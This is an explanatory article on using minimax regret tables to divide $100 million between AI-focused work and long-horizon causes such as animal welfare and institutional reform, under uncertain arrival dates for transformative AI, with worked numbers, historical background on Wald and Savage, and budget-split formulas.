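# Regret tables for dividing money between AI work and long-horizon causes when transformative AI may arrive around 2030 or 2070

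## What a regret table is and how to read one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows its arrival date, the year it will first exist, but donors have to plan anyway. Some fund AI-focused work, such as safety research and AI policy, hoping to make the arrival go well. Others fund long-horizon work, such as institutional reform and alternatives to animal farming, whose benefits build up over decades.

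Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between AI work and long-horizon causes. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, there is little time left to prepare for it, and it will disrupt any reform that needs forty years to work. If it arrives in 2070, the long-horizon causes have decades to work, but much of the safety research funded today may concern systems that nobody uses any more. The funder would know what to do given either date, but has to spend the money before knowing which one is right.

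In a regret table, each row is an option for the funder, each column is a possible arrival date for transformative AI, and each cell measures how far that option falls short of the best option for that date. The method comes from mid-twentieth-century statistics, and planners of long-lived public projects still use it, sometimes under the name "least worst regret". *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) lists proposals to apply it to the siting of facilities, waste management and flood defences.

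### From payoffs to regrets

A *scenario* is one possible arrival date for transformative AI, and each scenario has its own column in the table. The *payoff* of an option in a scenario is the good the option does if AI arrives on that date. The table below has two options and two scenarios, with payoffs in arbitrary units of welfare. The numbers are illustrative and aren't based on published estimates.

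| Payoff of $100 million | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused work | 120 | 10 |
| Long-horizon work | 30 | 60 |

Each row is better than the other in one column, so the funder has no option that is at least as good in both. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses the same kind of problem, with two actions and two possible states of the world, to show why uncertainty makes choosing hard. A person who does not know the true state cannot be sure of maximising welfare, because no single action does so in both states. They can only look for a reasonable way of choosing.

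An option's *regret* in a scenario is the best payoff in that scenario's column minus the option's own payoff. In the 2030 column the best payoff is 120, so AI-focused work has a regret of 120 − 120 = 0 and long-horizon work has a regret of 120 − 30 = 90. In the 2070 column the best payoff is 60, so AI-focused work has a regret of 60 − 10 = 50 and long-horizon work has a regret of 60 − 60 = 0.

| Regret | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2070 | Largest regret |
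|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused work | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Long-horizon work | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The last column shows the larger regret in each row. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. A funder who follows it gives the $100 million to AI-focused work, because its largest regret is 50, compared with 90 for the other option.

In symbols, write V(a, s) for the payoff of option a in scenario s, and let b stand for any option on the list, a included. Then:

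Regret: R(a, s) = [the maximum over b of V(b, s)] − V(a, s)

Minimax regret: choose the a that makes [the maximum over s of R(a, s)] as small as possible

The first maximum, taken down a column, is the best result anyone could have achieved for that arrival date. The second, taken along a row of regrets, shows the date for which the chosen option falls furthest short of the best result. Regret is never negative and every column contains at least one zero, so a table that breaks either rule has an arithmetic error.

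The 90 in the table measures the size of a mistake, whether or not anyone comes to feel regret about it. The American statistician Leonard Savage, who did most to establish the idea, used the word "loss" instead of "regret" in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). He thought "regret" was too emotionally charged and might make readers suppose that the person eventually finds out how large the loss was. A funder may never find out. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, nobody will observe what the same $100 million would have done in the other cause.

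Choosing AI-focused work caps the regret at 50 units, but in the 2070 scenario those 50 units are five-sixths of all the good the money could have done. Savage found the rule most persuasive where the cap is small next to the losses that other serious options might bring. Someone who holds the minimax option can then answer any critic that it can lose only a little, while the critic's favourite could lose many times as much. The funder has a much weaker reply, because the cap here is 50 against a possible loss of 90.

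### Maximin, the older rule

*Maximin*, a rule that predates regret, picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. It uses only the first table. The worst payoff is 10 units for AI-focused work, in the 2070 case, and 30 for long-horizon work, in the 2030 case, so a funder who follows maximin puts the whole $100 million into long-horizon work.

The two rules therefore give opposite advice on the same four numbers. Manski warns that people sometimes confuse them, though they agree only in special cases. Maximin guarantees a minimum amount of good, here 30 units whatever the arrival date. Minimax regret limits the shortfall from the best possible result, here to 50 units. A funder whose overriding concern is to avoid achieving almost nothing has a reason to prefer maximin, but that choice risks forgoing 90 units if AI arrives early.

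Maximin goes back to Abraham Wald, who between 1939 and 1950 rebuilt statistics as a theory of decisions. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces how Wald came to treat a statistical problem as a game against Nature, in which the statistician picks an action and Nature picks the true state of the world. Since Nature's choice is unknown, Wald thought it not unreasonable to act as if Nature were trying to make things as bad as possible, though he did not suppose that it really was. He minimized the largest loss, which is equivalent to maximizing the smallest payoff. By Giocoli's account, Wald was never fully committed to the rule and valued it largely for the theorems it helped to prove.

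### Why Savage measured regret instead

Savage replied in 1951, in a long review of Wald's last book for the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. He called Wald's version ultra-pessimistic and replaced it with the regret version. He later argued against Wald's version using the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing the ladder away and buying a new one costs 1 unit whether or not it is defective. Using it leads to an injury worth 10 units if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. The owner can first test the ladder for free. If it is defective, the owner loses at least 1 unit whatever they do, and they can be certain of losing no more only by throwing it away. So someone who minimises the largest possible loss, as Wald proposed, discards the ladder however strong the test evidence that it is sound. Savage called a rule with that consequence "utterly untenable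 for statistics".

Measuring regret fixes this problem. If the ladder is defective, buying a new one has a regret of 0 because it is the best available choice, while using the old one has a regret of 9. If the ladder is sound, buying has a regret of 2 and using the old one has a regret of 0. Suppose the test is wrong one time in twenty, whether the ladder is defective or sound. An owner who follows the test then has an average regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound. Both are far below the regret of 2 that an owner risks by always buying, so the test is worth following.

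The fault in the ladder case is general. A single scenario that is bad whatever one does can decide the whole choice. Anderson and Zachary describe a disaster in which every option does badly and the options barely differ. A planner who looks only at worst outcomes will choose whichever option is slightly less bad in the disaster, even if that means giving up large gains everywhere else. A table in Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006) shows the effect. One act yields 0 in the first state and 20 in the second; the other yields 1 and 10. Maximin favours the second act because it yields one unit more in the first state. Minimax regret favours the first act, which can fall short of the other by at most 1, while the second can fall short by 10. If the second act yielded 19.5 instead of 10 in the second state, it would fall short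 by only 0.5 there, and minimax regret would favour it too. Maximin gives the same answer in both cases because each act's worst outcome is in the first state.

The worked table has the same underlying weakness, although it is not a disaster case of this kind, since its two worst payoffs lie in different columns. Suppose that an arrival in 2030 would make the world 100 units worse off however the funder spends the money, and that the table-maker subtracts this from both entries in the 2030 column. AI-focused work then has payoffs of 20 and 10, long-horizon work has −70 and 60, and maximin switches to AI-focused work. Subtracting any amount over 20 units would have the same effect. The $100 million can still achieve as much as before, and the regrets are still 0 and 50 for AI-focused work and 90 and 0 for long-horizon work, because the 100 units come off both the best payoff and the chosen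 payoff.

Savage noticed the same thing in a guessing game with coins, where a tax or bonus that depended on the coins, and not on the player's guess, dropped out of the loss. To use maximin on the state of the world, the funder would have to estimate how good life will be after an early arrival and after a late one, which is a far larger question than where to send $100 million. With regret, the funder needs to estimate only the difference the money makes. Anderson and Zachary give a similar case from British energy planning. If homes switch to hydrogen heating, the cost of the hydrogen network could dominate a decision based on worst-case cost about how many power stations to build, even though the number built does not affect that cost.

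Anderson and Zachary compared choosing by worst cost with choosing by worst regret on random problems with no special structure. Each problem had two equally likely scenarios and three options, with every cost drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was about 0.343 under the worst-cost rule and about 0.329 under the worst-regret rule, an improvement of some 4 per cent. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, constructed an example in which minimax regret is ultra-pessimistic in Savage's sense and Wald's version is not. The argument about disasters is a good reason to prefer regret in a table where background conditions differ greatly between columns, as they surely do between a world with transformative AI in 2030 and one without it until 2070, but it does not prove that regret is the better rule everywhere.

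Accounts differ on who came up with the idea. Wald never mentioned the regret version in print and told Savage in conversation that Savage had invented it. Savage had thought it was Wald's, because the two versions coincide when the best attainable income is zero in every state, as it is in the problems Wald regarded as typical. Sinn (1980) credits Jürg Niehans, in 1948, as well as Savage.

The 1951 review also defends the rule in a way that suits a foundation better than a lone donor. Savage thought that an individual always has some opinion about which state is likely and can act on it, but a group has no single opinion. Giocoli reports that Savage proposed the rule as a compromise for people who must act together, one that goes against each person's view as little as possible. Suppose one trustee on a board is sure of 2030 and another is sure of 2070. If the board funds AI-focused work,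 the second trustee believes it has lost 50 units. If it funds long-horizon work, the first believes it has lost 90. Minimax regret keeps the larger of the losses the trustees see as small as possible, and the board doesn't have to settle who is right.

Giocoli notes that by 1961 Savage himself had turned from minimax to personal probabilities and was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure." Savage was judging the hope that one rule could settle nearly every problem in statistics, and a funder with one decision to make needs much less than that. Manski still recommends minimax regret for public policy, but claims only that a choice made by it is reasonable, because no option can be called optimal when none is best in every scenario.

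### What the funder has to supply

The rule requires a payoff for every option in every scenario, which means four numbers for the worked table. Rankings aren't enough, because regret is calculated by subtracting one payoff from another. The payoffs also have to be comparable across scenarios. Puppe and Schlag point out that this requirement is easy to miss, since each regret compares payoffs within only one scenario. But the rule then compares the regret of 90 in the 2030 scenario with the regret of 50 in the 2070 scenario. Suppose the table-maker decides that a unit of good in the 2030 scenario should count for half as much. The 2030 payoffs become 60 and 15, the regret of long-horizon work falls from 90 to 45, and the recommendation changes from AI work to long-horizon work.

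The funder can fill in the table and apply the rule without saying whether 2030 is more likely than 2070, which helps when experts disagree and any probability would look arbitrary. Anderson and Zachary add that public bodies like a clear-cut procedure because it protects them from suspicion of favouritism. However, the rule still weights the dates implicitly. With two options and two dates, minimax regret always picks the same option as adding up each row (here 130 against 90), which is how someone who thought the dates equally likely would choose.

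Anderson and Zachary also assume, as the table's layout requires, that the funder makes a single decision and that this decision does not change the scenarios. Real funders decide again every year, and some AI policy work aims to delay the arrival of transformative AI. A funder who thought $100 million could shift the date by much would need a different kind of table.

Whoever makes the table must still choose the options, the dates and the unit, and no rule settles these choices. Regret compares each option with the best one on the list, so adding an option can change the regrets of the others. A table with columns only for 2030 and 2070 ignores an arrival in 2045, and Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up with an equally arbitrary handful of scenarios. The 50 and the 90 are amounts of lost welfare, but a funder could instead count the resources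 that each mistake wastes.

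## Estimating what each cause achieves if AI arrives early or late

Each cell of the payoff table is a conditional estimate. One cell, for example, gives how much better the world would turn out if the funder spent $100 million on AI-focused work now instead of leaving the money unspent, assuming transformative AI arrives in 2030. Nobody can look up these values, but each can be broken into parts that are easier to argue about than the total, and a few of the parts have evidence behind them.

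The closest published attempt at the top row is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Forethought is a research group that studies how to prepare for transformative AI. Its note compares the *leverage* of AI work under different dates, meaning the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives on a given date. The dates are for fully automated AI research and development, a narrower milestone than transformative AI. Forethought splits the impact in two:

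Takeover impact = (reduction in the probability of an AI takeover) × (value of the future if no takeover happens)

Trajectory impact = (increase in the value of a future without a takeover) × (probability that no takeover happens)

Research on keeping AI systems under human control has takeover impact. Work to stop a small group of people from using AI to seize power has trajectory impact, since it improves futures in which AI has not taken over. Many grants have both. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point does twice as much good if the future it protects is twice as good. People who argue about when transformative AI will arrive tend to overlook this and focus on how much risk a grant can remove.

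### AI-focused work if AI arrives in 2030

The worked table gives this cell its largest payoff, 120 units. One argument for a high figure is that a private funder supplies a larger share of the whole effort if AI arrives early. In Forethought's picture of a very early arrival, the US government has made no major investment in AI safety and no binding international agreements exist. The risk is probably higher too, because Forethought expects AI to improve faster after an early arrival than after a late one. The most practical safeguards use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and they work less well if the stronger ones improve very quickly. A funder aiming at 2030 also has a fair idea of which companies, techniques and governments will matter.

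Forethought mentions one reason the risk may be lower if AI arrives early. Today's models learn from human writing, which gives them a deep grasp of human values and may make them unusually easy to align. AI that arrives early will probably come from this kind of model, so money spent on AI work may have less risk to remove.

The main argument for a lower figure is that there is little time to spend the money well. Forethought expects people who care about AI safety to be fairly rich if AI arrives very soon, because many of them hold investments in leading AI companies, but it doubts they could spend most of that money effectively in time. New researchers need training and new organisations take time to set up, so skilled people run short before money does. Forethought is worried about tens of billions of dollars, far more than $100 million, but groups funded by the $100 million would compete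 for the same few people. If they can't hire, the money may do little beyond raising salaries.

How much the money achieves therefore depends heavily on what it buys. Forethought rates detailed plans that use techniques available now as most valuable under short timelines, and outreach to school and university students as much less valuable.

As an illustration, the 120 could come from assuming that the $100 million would do 200 units of good if the organisations receiving it could use all of it effectively before 2030, but that they can use only 60 per cent. The cell is then 200 × 0.6 = 120. It falls to 60 if they can use only 30 per cent and rises to 200 if they can use everything. A funder can investigate the share they can use by asking likely recipients what they would do with the money and whom they would hire. The 200 is much harder to check because it depends on how much a given piece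 of research or policy lowers the chance of disaster, which nobody has measured.

### How good a future the money protects

Forethought's note covers three scenarios. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. If it happens by the end of 2035, the United States probably still leads but China may have overtaken it, and AI at the present level or better has had about a decade to spread through the economy. If it happens by 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. AI safety researchers have had twenty more years to work out a strategy, though they may find few good uses for their money if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China.

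Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated the value of the future in these scenarios, assuming no AI takeover. They supposed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible, and multiplied together the chances of getting past four obstacles. Each chance assumes that the obstacles in the rows above it have been overcome.

| Estimate, if no AI takeover happens | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
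|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

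Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than twenty people control almost all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are "good enough" if people who held them would, after careful reflection, aim at something close to the best future. The fourth row covers people fixing their values too early or adopting harmful ideas, and groups with different values failing to strike deals.

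The top-left figure is an example of how these estimates are calculated. For 2027, Mia puts the chance that the United States gains a decisive lead over every other country at 85 per cent, and the chance of a coup in that case at 22 per cent. For China, the chances are 10 per cent and about 50 per cent. The chance of extreme concentration is then 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24 per cent, which leaves a 76 per cent chance of avoiding it. By 2045, Mia thinks a decisive Chinese lead is more likely than an American one, at 50 per cent against 35 per cent.

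Mia and Will both estimate that the future is worth most in the middle scenario, where AI arrives in 2035. By the published figures, it is worth 29 per cent more in that scenario than in the 2027 one on Mia's estimates, and 54 per cent more on Will's. Compared with the 2045 scenario, it is worth 93 per cent more on Mia's estimates and 58 per cent more on Will's. The 93 per cent looks too high, because Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14. Correcting this would lower it to about 75 per cent.

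Forethought attributes the drop after 2035 mainly to the growing influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's. In the two authors' estimates, most of Mia's drop comes from failures of reflection and bargaining, while most of Will's comes from the values of those in power, so they agree on the pattern partly for different reasons.

They disagree much more about the level. Mia's figures are three to five times Will's, mostly because Will thinks good enough values are far rarer. The gap matters little to a funder comparing one AI safety grant across dates, but it matters a lot to one comparing AI safety with work on farm animals, because on Will's figures preventing a takeover protects a much less valuable future.

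Forethought calls the note rough and several of its probabilities "illegible guesses". It initially expected later arrivals to bring better futures, but changed its view while making the estimates. It adds that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. It still holds that the calculation should include the value of the future.

In the note, Forethought gives different advice for different resources. For someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, the 2027 scenario is the better target if they could cut the risk there by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet this condition, and advises them to focus on the shorter timelines. It advises funders to focus nearer to 2035, when they will have had time to build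 up their grants and may be able to hire many human-level AI researchers under human control. For work on trajectory impact, it tentatively recommends 2045, because the value of that work depends on humanity having avoided a takeover, which is more likely by then.

Forethought's advice to funders doesn't carry over directly to the worked table, because the advice is about money that a funder can invest and then spend close to the arrival date, whereas the table is about $100 million spent now. A grant paid out this year doesn't grow in the stock market and can't be used to hire the AI researchers of 2035. The published figures for the value of the future do carry over. The figures for 2045 are between about half and nearly all of those for the two earlier dates, so a funder could reasonably multiply the takeover impact of late-arrival work by something between 0.5 and 1.

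### AI-focused work if AI arrives in 2070

Arrival in 2070 is 25 years later than Forethought's last scenario, so a funder has very little evidence for filling in this cell. The worked table puts it at 10 units, a twelfth of the early figure. The lower value of the future can explain a halving at most, so the rest of the drop must come from the money making less difference.

The $100 million spent on AI work could make less difference if AI arrives around 2070, because much of today's research may be obsolete by then. Over forty years, governments, companies and other donors also have time to notice the risk and spend far more on it, so much of what the money achieved would have happened anyway. Forethought also expects the total risk to be lower on longer timelines, so there is less of it to remove.

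Some of the spending aimed at an early arrival keeps its value if AI comes late because, as Forethought points out, it also builds a research community that can turn to other problems. The effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, a community is nearly seven times as large after twenty years. If a grant makes the community slightly larger today and that gain grows at the same rate, even a little field-building could be worth more by 2070 than all the research funded alongside it. But Forethought warns that movements can also fizzle out or drift from their values, so forty years of steady growth is not a safe assumption.

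Some AI-focused grants achieve more the later AI arrives. Forethought's examples include building up AI safety research in China and supporting political candidates early in their careers. Both cells in the AI row must describe the same $100 million of grants, so these grants can't be counted in the 2070 column and replaced with emergency safety plans in the 2030 column. A budget heavy on field-building might achieve 40 units for a 2070 arrival, but it would then achieve fewer than 120 for a 2030 arrival.

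If AI arrives late, there is no rush, so the estimate assumes the whole $100 million is used well and again starts from 200 units. That is halved because the future is assumed to be worth half as much as after an early arrival. If a tenth of the remaining effect survives both obsolescence and crowding, the cell is 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10. If only a twentieth survives, the cell is 5. If a fifth survives and the future is worth as much as after an early arrival, the cell is 40.

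### Long-horizon work if AI arrives in 2030

If AI arrives early, some benefits of long-horizon work come before 2030, AI wipes out others or makes them redundant, and the rest continue afterward.

Long-horizon work delivers very little of its benefit before 2030, and efforts to help farmed animals are an example. In *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, Hazo examined how soon the main interventions could benefit living animals. American beef cattle are 18 to 22 months old at slaughter, so a fall in demand for beef today mostly affects animals that farmers have yet to breed. Switching from caged to cage-free eggs often means rebuilding barns, which takes months or years. Meat companies that adopt slower-growing chickens must first build up several generations of breeding birds. Cultivated meat, which is grown from cells and is a central hope for replacing animal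 farming, was on sale only in tiny quantities, and Hazo did not expect it to take a significant share of the market in time.

Benefits that AI wipes out count the same as benefits it makes redundant, because in both cases the funder's money makes no difference from then on. If AI upends the food industry, a company's promise to buy cage-free eggs may lapse because the company no longer exists. If AI makes meat substitutes so cheap that farms close anyway, the campaign for substitutes succeeds, but the farms would have closed without the funder's money.

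The third group determines the size of this cell. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity trying to establish the scientific study of wild animals' welfare, is a useful case. In *Transformative AI and wild animals*, its strategy director considered which parts of that work would still be worth doing if AI that outperforms highly trained people came within twenty years. AI could take over much of the theory and computer modelling, so there is little point in people spending years on it now. AI would be slower to replace physiological experiments and fieldwork, such as collecting blood samples, and without the data they produce it would give poor advice about wild animals, however clever it was.

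The strategy director considers legitimacy even more important. Few decision-makers have heard of wild animal welfare, and if they still don't take it seriously when AI arrives, they won't use AI to improve it. So a respected field would still be useful afterwards. The author admits that this is a "suspiciously convenient" conclusion for an academic. The argument still has some force, and it applies to other causes that depend on persuading people in power.

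Institutional reform may hold its value even better after AI arrives, though it could also fail completely. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) examines what holds poor countries back and which of those obstacles AI could remove. AI looks most promising against disease and poor harvests, and much less promising against bad government. Where institutions already work, AI can help collect taxes and detect fraud, but where rulers extract wealth from their citizens, it makes surveillance cheaper and reduces the rulers' need for the population's labour. A reform that takes hold before AI arrives could therefore be worth more than it would have been without AI, but a half-finished one could be worth nothing, and most reforms that begin now will be half-finished in 2030.

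The worked table uses 30, assuming that no benefits arrive before 2030 and that half of the 60 units the work would otherwise produce by 2070 still occur after AI arrives. The figure would be 6 if a tenth still occurred and 45 if three-quarters did. It could be far higher if AI locked good institutions in place for centuries, but a funder would need a specific reason to expect that of a particular reform.

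### Fast programmes for animals and for the poor

Some donors respond to short timelines by staying with their cause and choosing programmes that produce results quickly. Hazo recommends this, at least at the margin, to anyone who expects AI soon and thinks today's work won't matter afterwards. Slaughter equipment is the best example. A machine that stuns shrimp or fish before slaughter, or gives chickens a less painful death, starts to help as soon as someone installs it, and a few slaughterhouses handle the animals from many farms.

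A commenter on Hazo's post compared two hypothetical programmes, one that saves 4 animals a year for as long as farming lasts and another that saves 5 a year for ten years. The first saves more animals if farming ends in twenty years (80 against 50), but the second saves more if it ends in ten (50 against 40).

Another commenter, who works on corporate campaigns, thought Hazo had overstated how long they take. Breeders have already built up stocks of slower-growing chickens, so expanding them now takes only a year or two, and companies often begin to phase in cage-free eggs as soon as they promise to. This commenter added that changing the breed does much more for a chicken's welfare than changing how it dies, so a quicker programme may achieve less if it helps each animal only a little. A third reply was that animal work looks good even with a 30 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe soon,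 because there is a 70 per cent chance of avoiding one. That may well be right, but it affects how much weight each column deserves and doesn't change the number in any cell.

Donors to global health have had the same debate. ScienceMon, a biologist who has pledged to give to charity, argued in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025) that if superintelligence goes horribly, no one will be left to help in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, no one will need much help. Both outcomes favour giving heavily to global health now. Caleb Maresca replied that there are outcomes in between, such as AI displacing almost all human labour and leaving billions of people without work or savings. A donor who had saved would then have more to give them. Tristan Cook thought money would most likely be useless by then and sided with giving early.

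Jackson Wagner raised the objection that bears most directly on the worked table. Wagner wrote that it "almost seems like parody" to become convinced that AI is about to transform the world and then put everything into quick welfare gains, without trying to influence the transformation. In a later reply Wagner was milder, and called giving to effective global health charities very admirable. The objection still applies to a large funder, who would have to compare a fast health programme with AI-focused work at 120 units, as well as with long-horizon work at 30, if AI arrives in 2030.

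How much an early arrival reduces the value of a health programme depends on when the programme's benefits come. GiveWell (2020), a charity evaluator, discounts future income gains by 4 per cent a year but doesn't discount deaths averted. At that rate, an income gain due in thirty years counts for about 31 per cent of the same gain today. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* recalculates GiveWell's results at different rates and shows that the estimated value of deworming children depends heavily on the rate, because most of the benefit is higher earnings decades later. The estimated value of programmes that mainly prevent deaths depends on it much less. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* similarly argues that anyone who expects AI to bring very rapid growth should be much less excited about deworming and other programmes that raise incomes slowly.

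A funder who uses GiveWell's 4 per cent discount rate in a regret table has to remove the part that covers AI's arrival. The rate is the sum of 1.7 percentage points for rising incomes, 0.9 for benefits that compound over time, such as lower stress, and 1.4 for the chance that some upheaval stops the benefits from materialising. GiveWell includes major changes in economic structure among these upheavals. A table with a column for each arrival date already sets when that change comes, so discounting for it would count it twice.

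Small changes to the discount rate matter much less than the choice of AI scenario. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026), written for the research reviewer The Unjournal, recommends 4.3 per cent instead of 4, with enormous uncertainty. That change reduces the thirty-year gain from 31 to 28 per cent of its undiscounted value, whereas the gain counts for almost nothing if AI arrives in 2030 and makes everyone rich.

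Large funders have begun to act partly on this reasoning. In July 2026 the American grantmaker Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell-recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the main reason was that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years and wants to fill gaps now. AI was a secondary reason, because a safe transition could make the world far richer and reduce the need for such giving later.

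There is also a limit to how much money fast programmes can absorb. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the think tank Center for Global Development, suggests that the AI boom could bring $50 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending, but warns that organisations delivering services in person can grow only so fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) also raises doubt about whether there will be enough concrete plans to fund. A single gift of $100 million would be easier to absorb. According to *4 Urgent projects you can fund in Animal Welfare*, the main animal welfare funds estimate that they could take in an extra $120 million in 2026.

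Some slow health work becomes more valuable if AI arrives early. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on global health in an era of transformative AI, a 2026 call worth $10 million to $30 million, describes a scenario in which AI compresses decades of medical discovery into a few years. Clinical trials, drug approval and distribution would then delay treatment, and poor countries need a long time to build capacity in all three. Tax systems that rely on wages might also need rebuilding. But work with a long lead time may not be ready by 2030, however valuable it would be then.

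A shrimp stunner that a producer installs next year does about the same good by 2030 whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2070. Its row in a payoff table would therefore have similar numbers in both columns, apart from any good it does after 2030. Long-horizon work has a payoff of 30 if AI arrives early and 60 if it arrives late. A funder who finds the case for fast programmes convincing should give them their own row, because including them in long-horizon work would raise the 30 without making any slow reform more robust to early AI.

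### Long-horizon work if AI arrives in 2070

The value in this cell depends on how many of the roughly 44 years between the end of 2026 and 2070 are left once the work matures. Wild Animal Initiative's strategy director guesses that wild animal welfare will take about twenty years to become a robust science that decision-makers listen to. If a long-horizon budget takes that long to mature and then produces 2.5 units of good a year, it has 24 productive years before 2070 and yields 60 units, the figure in the worked table. It would yield 85 units if it matured in ten years and 35 if it took thirty.

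These totals include effects only up to 2070. A funder who values AI-focused work for its effects on later centuries should also count any effects of reforms that last as long.

The estimate of 2.5 units a year should already allow for failure, since governments change, funders lose interest and laws go unenforced with or without AI. As a rough guide, at GiveWell's rate of 1.4 per cent a year, upheavals would remove about a quarter of a benefit due in twenty years. The estimate should also exclude anything that would have happened anyway. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2070, there will still be forty years of ordinary technical progress, and some of it will go into meat substitutes regardless of who funds them now.

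### Ranges for the four cells

The ranges below come from the illustrative calculations above. They show how far each cell moves under different assumptions and aren't statistical confidence intervals.

| Cell | Worked value | Range | What moves it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused work, 2030 | 120 | 60 to 200 | Share of the money that recipients can use well in time | Judgement about the effect on risk; a funder can investigate the share |
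| AI-focused work, 2070 | 10 | 5 to 40 | Share of the effect that survives; value of the future | Judgement throughout |
| Long-horizon work, 2030 | 30 | 6 to 45 | Share of the benefits that carries through | Judgement, apart from evidence that little arrives by 2030 |
| Long-horizon work, 2070 | 60 | 35 to 85 | Years until the work matures | Partly evidence on how long similar programmes take |

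Of the four estimates, the payoff of long-horizon work if AI arrives late has the best support, because people have run breeding programmes, barn conversions and legal campaigns before and know roughly how long they take. The good this work does per year is still a guess. Each of the other three estimates depends most on a number describing something that has never happened.

The recommendation depends more on some cells than on others. AI-focused work remains the minimax regret choice when its 2070 payoff, or either long-horizon payoff, varies across its whole range and the other three cells stay at their worked values. The recommendation comes closest to changing when long-horizon work matures in ten years. Its 2070 payoff then rises to 85 and, if half still carries through, its 2030 payoff rises to 42.5. The largest regret is then 75 for AI-focused work and 77.5 for long-horizon work.

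Changing only the 2030 payoff of AI-focused work can reverse the choice. At 80 units the two options tie, with a largest regret of 50 each, and below 80 the funder should choose long-horizon work. In the illustrative calculation, 80 units means that recipients can put 40 per cent of the money to good use before AI arrives. A funder with time to research only one number behind the table should research that share.

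## From regrets to a budget split, now and over time

A funder can also *split* the $100 million, giving a share f to AI-focused work and the rest to long-horizon work. Suppose for now that returns are proportional to spending, so half the money does half the good, and that the good done by the two parts can be added together.

A split then achieves 120f + 30(1 − f) units if AI arrives in 2030 and 10f + 60(1 − f) units if it arrives in 2070. The best possible payoffs are still 120 and 60, because no mixture beats the better option when the date is certain. The regrets are therefore:

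Regret if AI arrives in 2030: 90(1 − f)

Regret if AI arrives in 2070: 50f

| Share to AI-focused work | Regret, 2030 | Regret, 2070 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 50% | 45 | 25 | 45 |
| 64% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 80% | 18 | 40 | 40 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

As f rises, the 2030 regret falls and the 2070 regret grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 90(1 − f) = 50f gives f = 90/140, or about 64 per cent. The funder gives about $64 million to AI-focused work and $36 million to long-horizon work. The largest regret is then about 32 units, compared with 50 for the best undivided choice.

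This split is not the best choice for either date. It does 88 units of good if AI arrives in 2030 and 28 if it arrives in 2070. Someone who thought the two dates equally likely would expect 65 units from AI-focused work alone and 58 from the split, so they would give up 7 expected units for the protection.

The two trustees who disagreed about the date would now each believe that the board had lost 32 units. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, sees a political advantage in this kind of division. Groups often struggle to choose between two whole policies that different factions favour, and a division gives them something to bargain over.

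Maximin also splits the budget when splits are allowed. It gives 21 per cent to AI-focused work, which guarantees about 49 units at either date. Subtracting 100 units from both 2030 payoffs, as in the earlier example of a harmful early arrival, raises that share to 93 per cent but leaves the minimax regret share at 64 per cent.

### Manski's formula and the x-pox case

Manski derived the same kind of rule for a planner who must divide patients between two treatments, A and B, without knowing which is better. The general version appears in Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. Let M(A) be the largest advantage that A could have over B in any possible state of the world, and M(B) the largest advantage that B could have over A. Then:

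Share receiving B = M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]

If AI-focused work is B, M(B) is 90 and M(A) is 50, which again gives 90/140. Each option's share is proportional to what the funder could lose by leaving it out.

Often the planner knows one treatment well and is unsure only about the other. Suppose the familiar treatment A yields W(A) for certain, while the new treatment B could yield anything from L(B) to U(B). Then M(B) is U(B) − W(A), M(A) is W(A) − L(B), and the formula becomes:

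Share receiving B = [U(B) − W(A)] / [U(B) − L(B)]

The funder needs the general version because the payoffs of both options depend on the arrival date.

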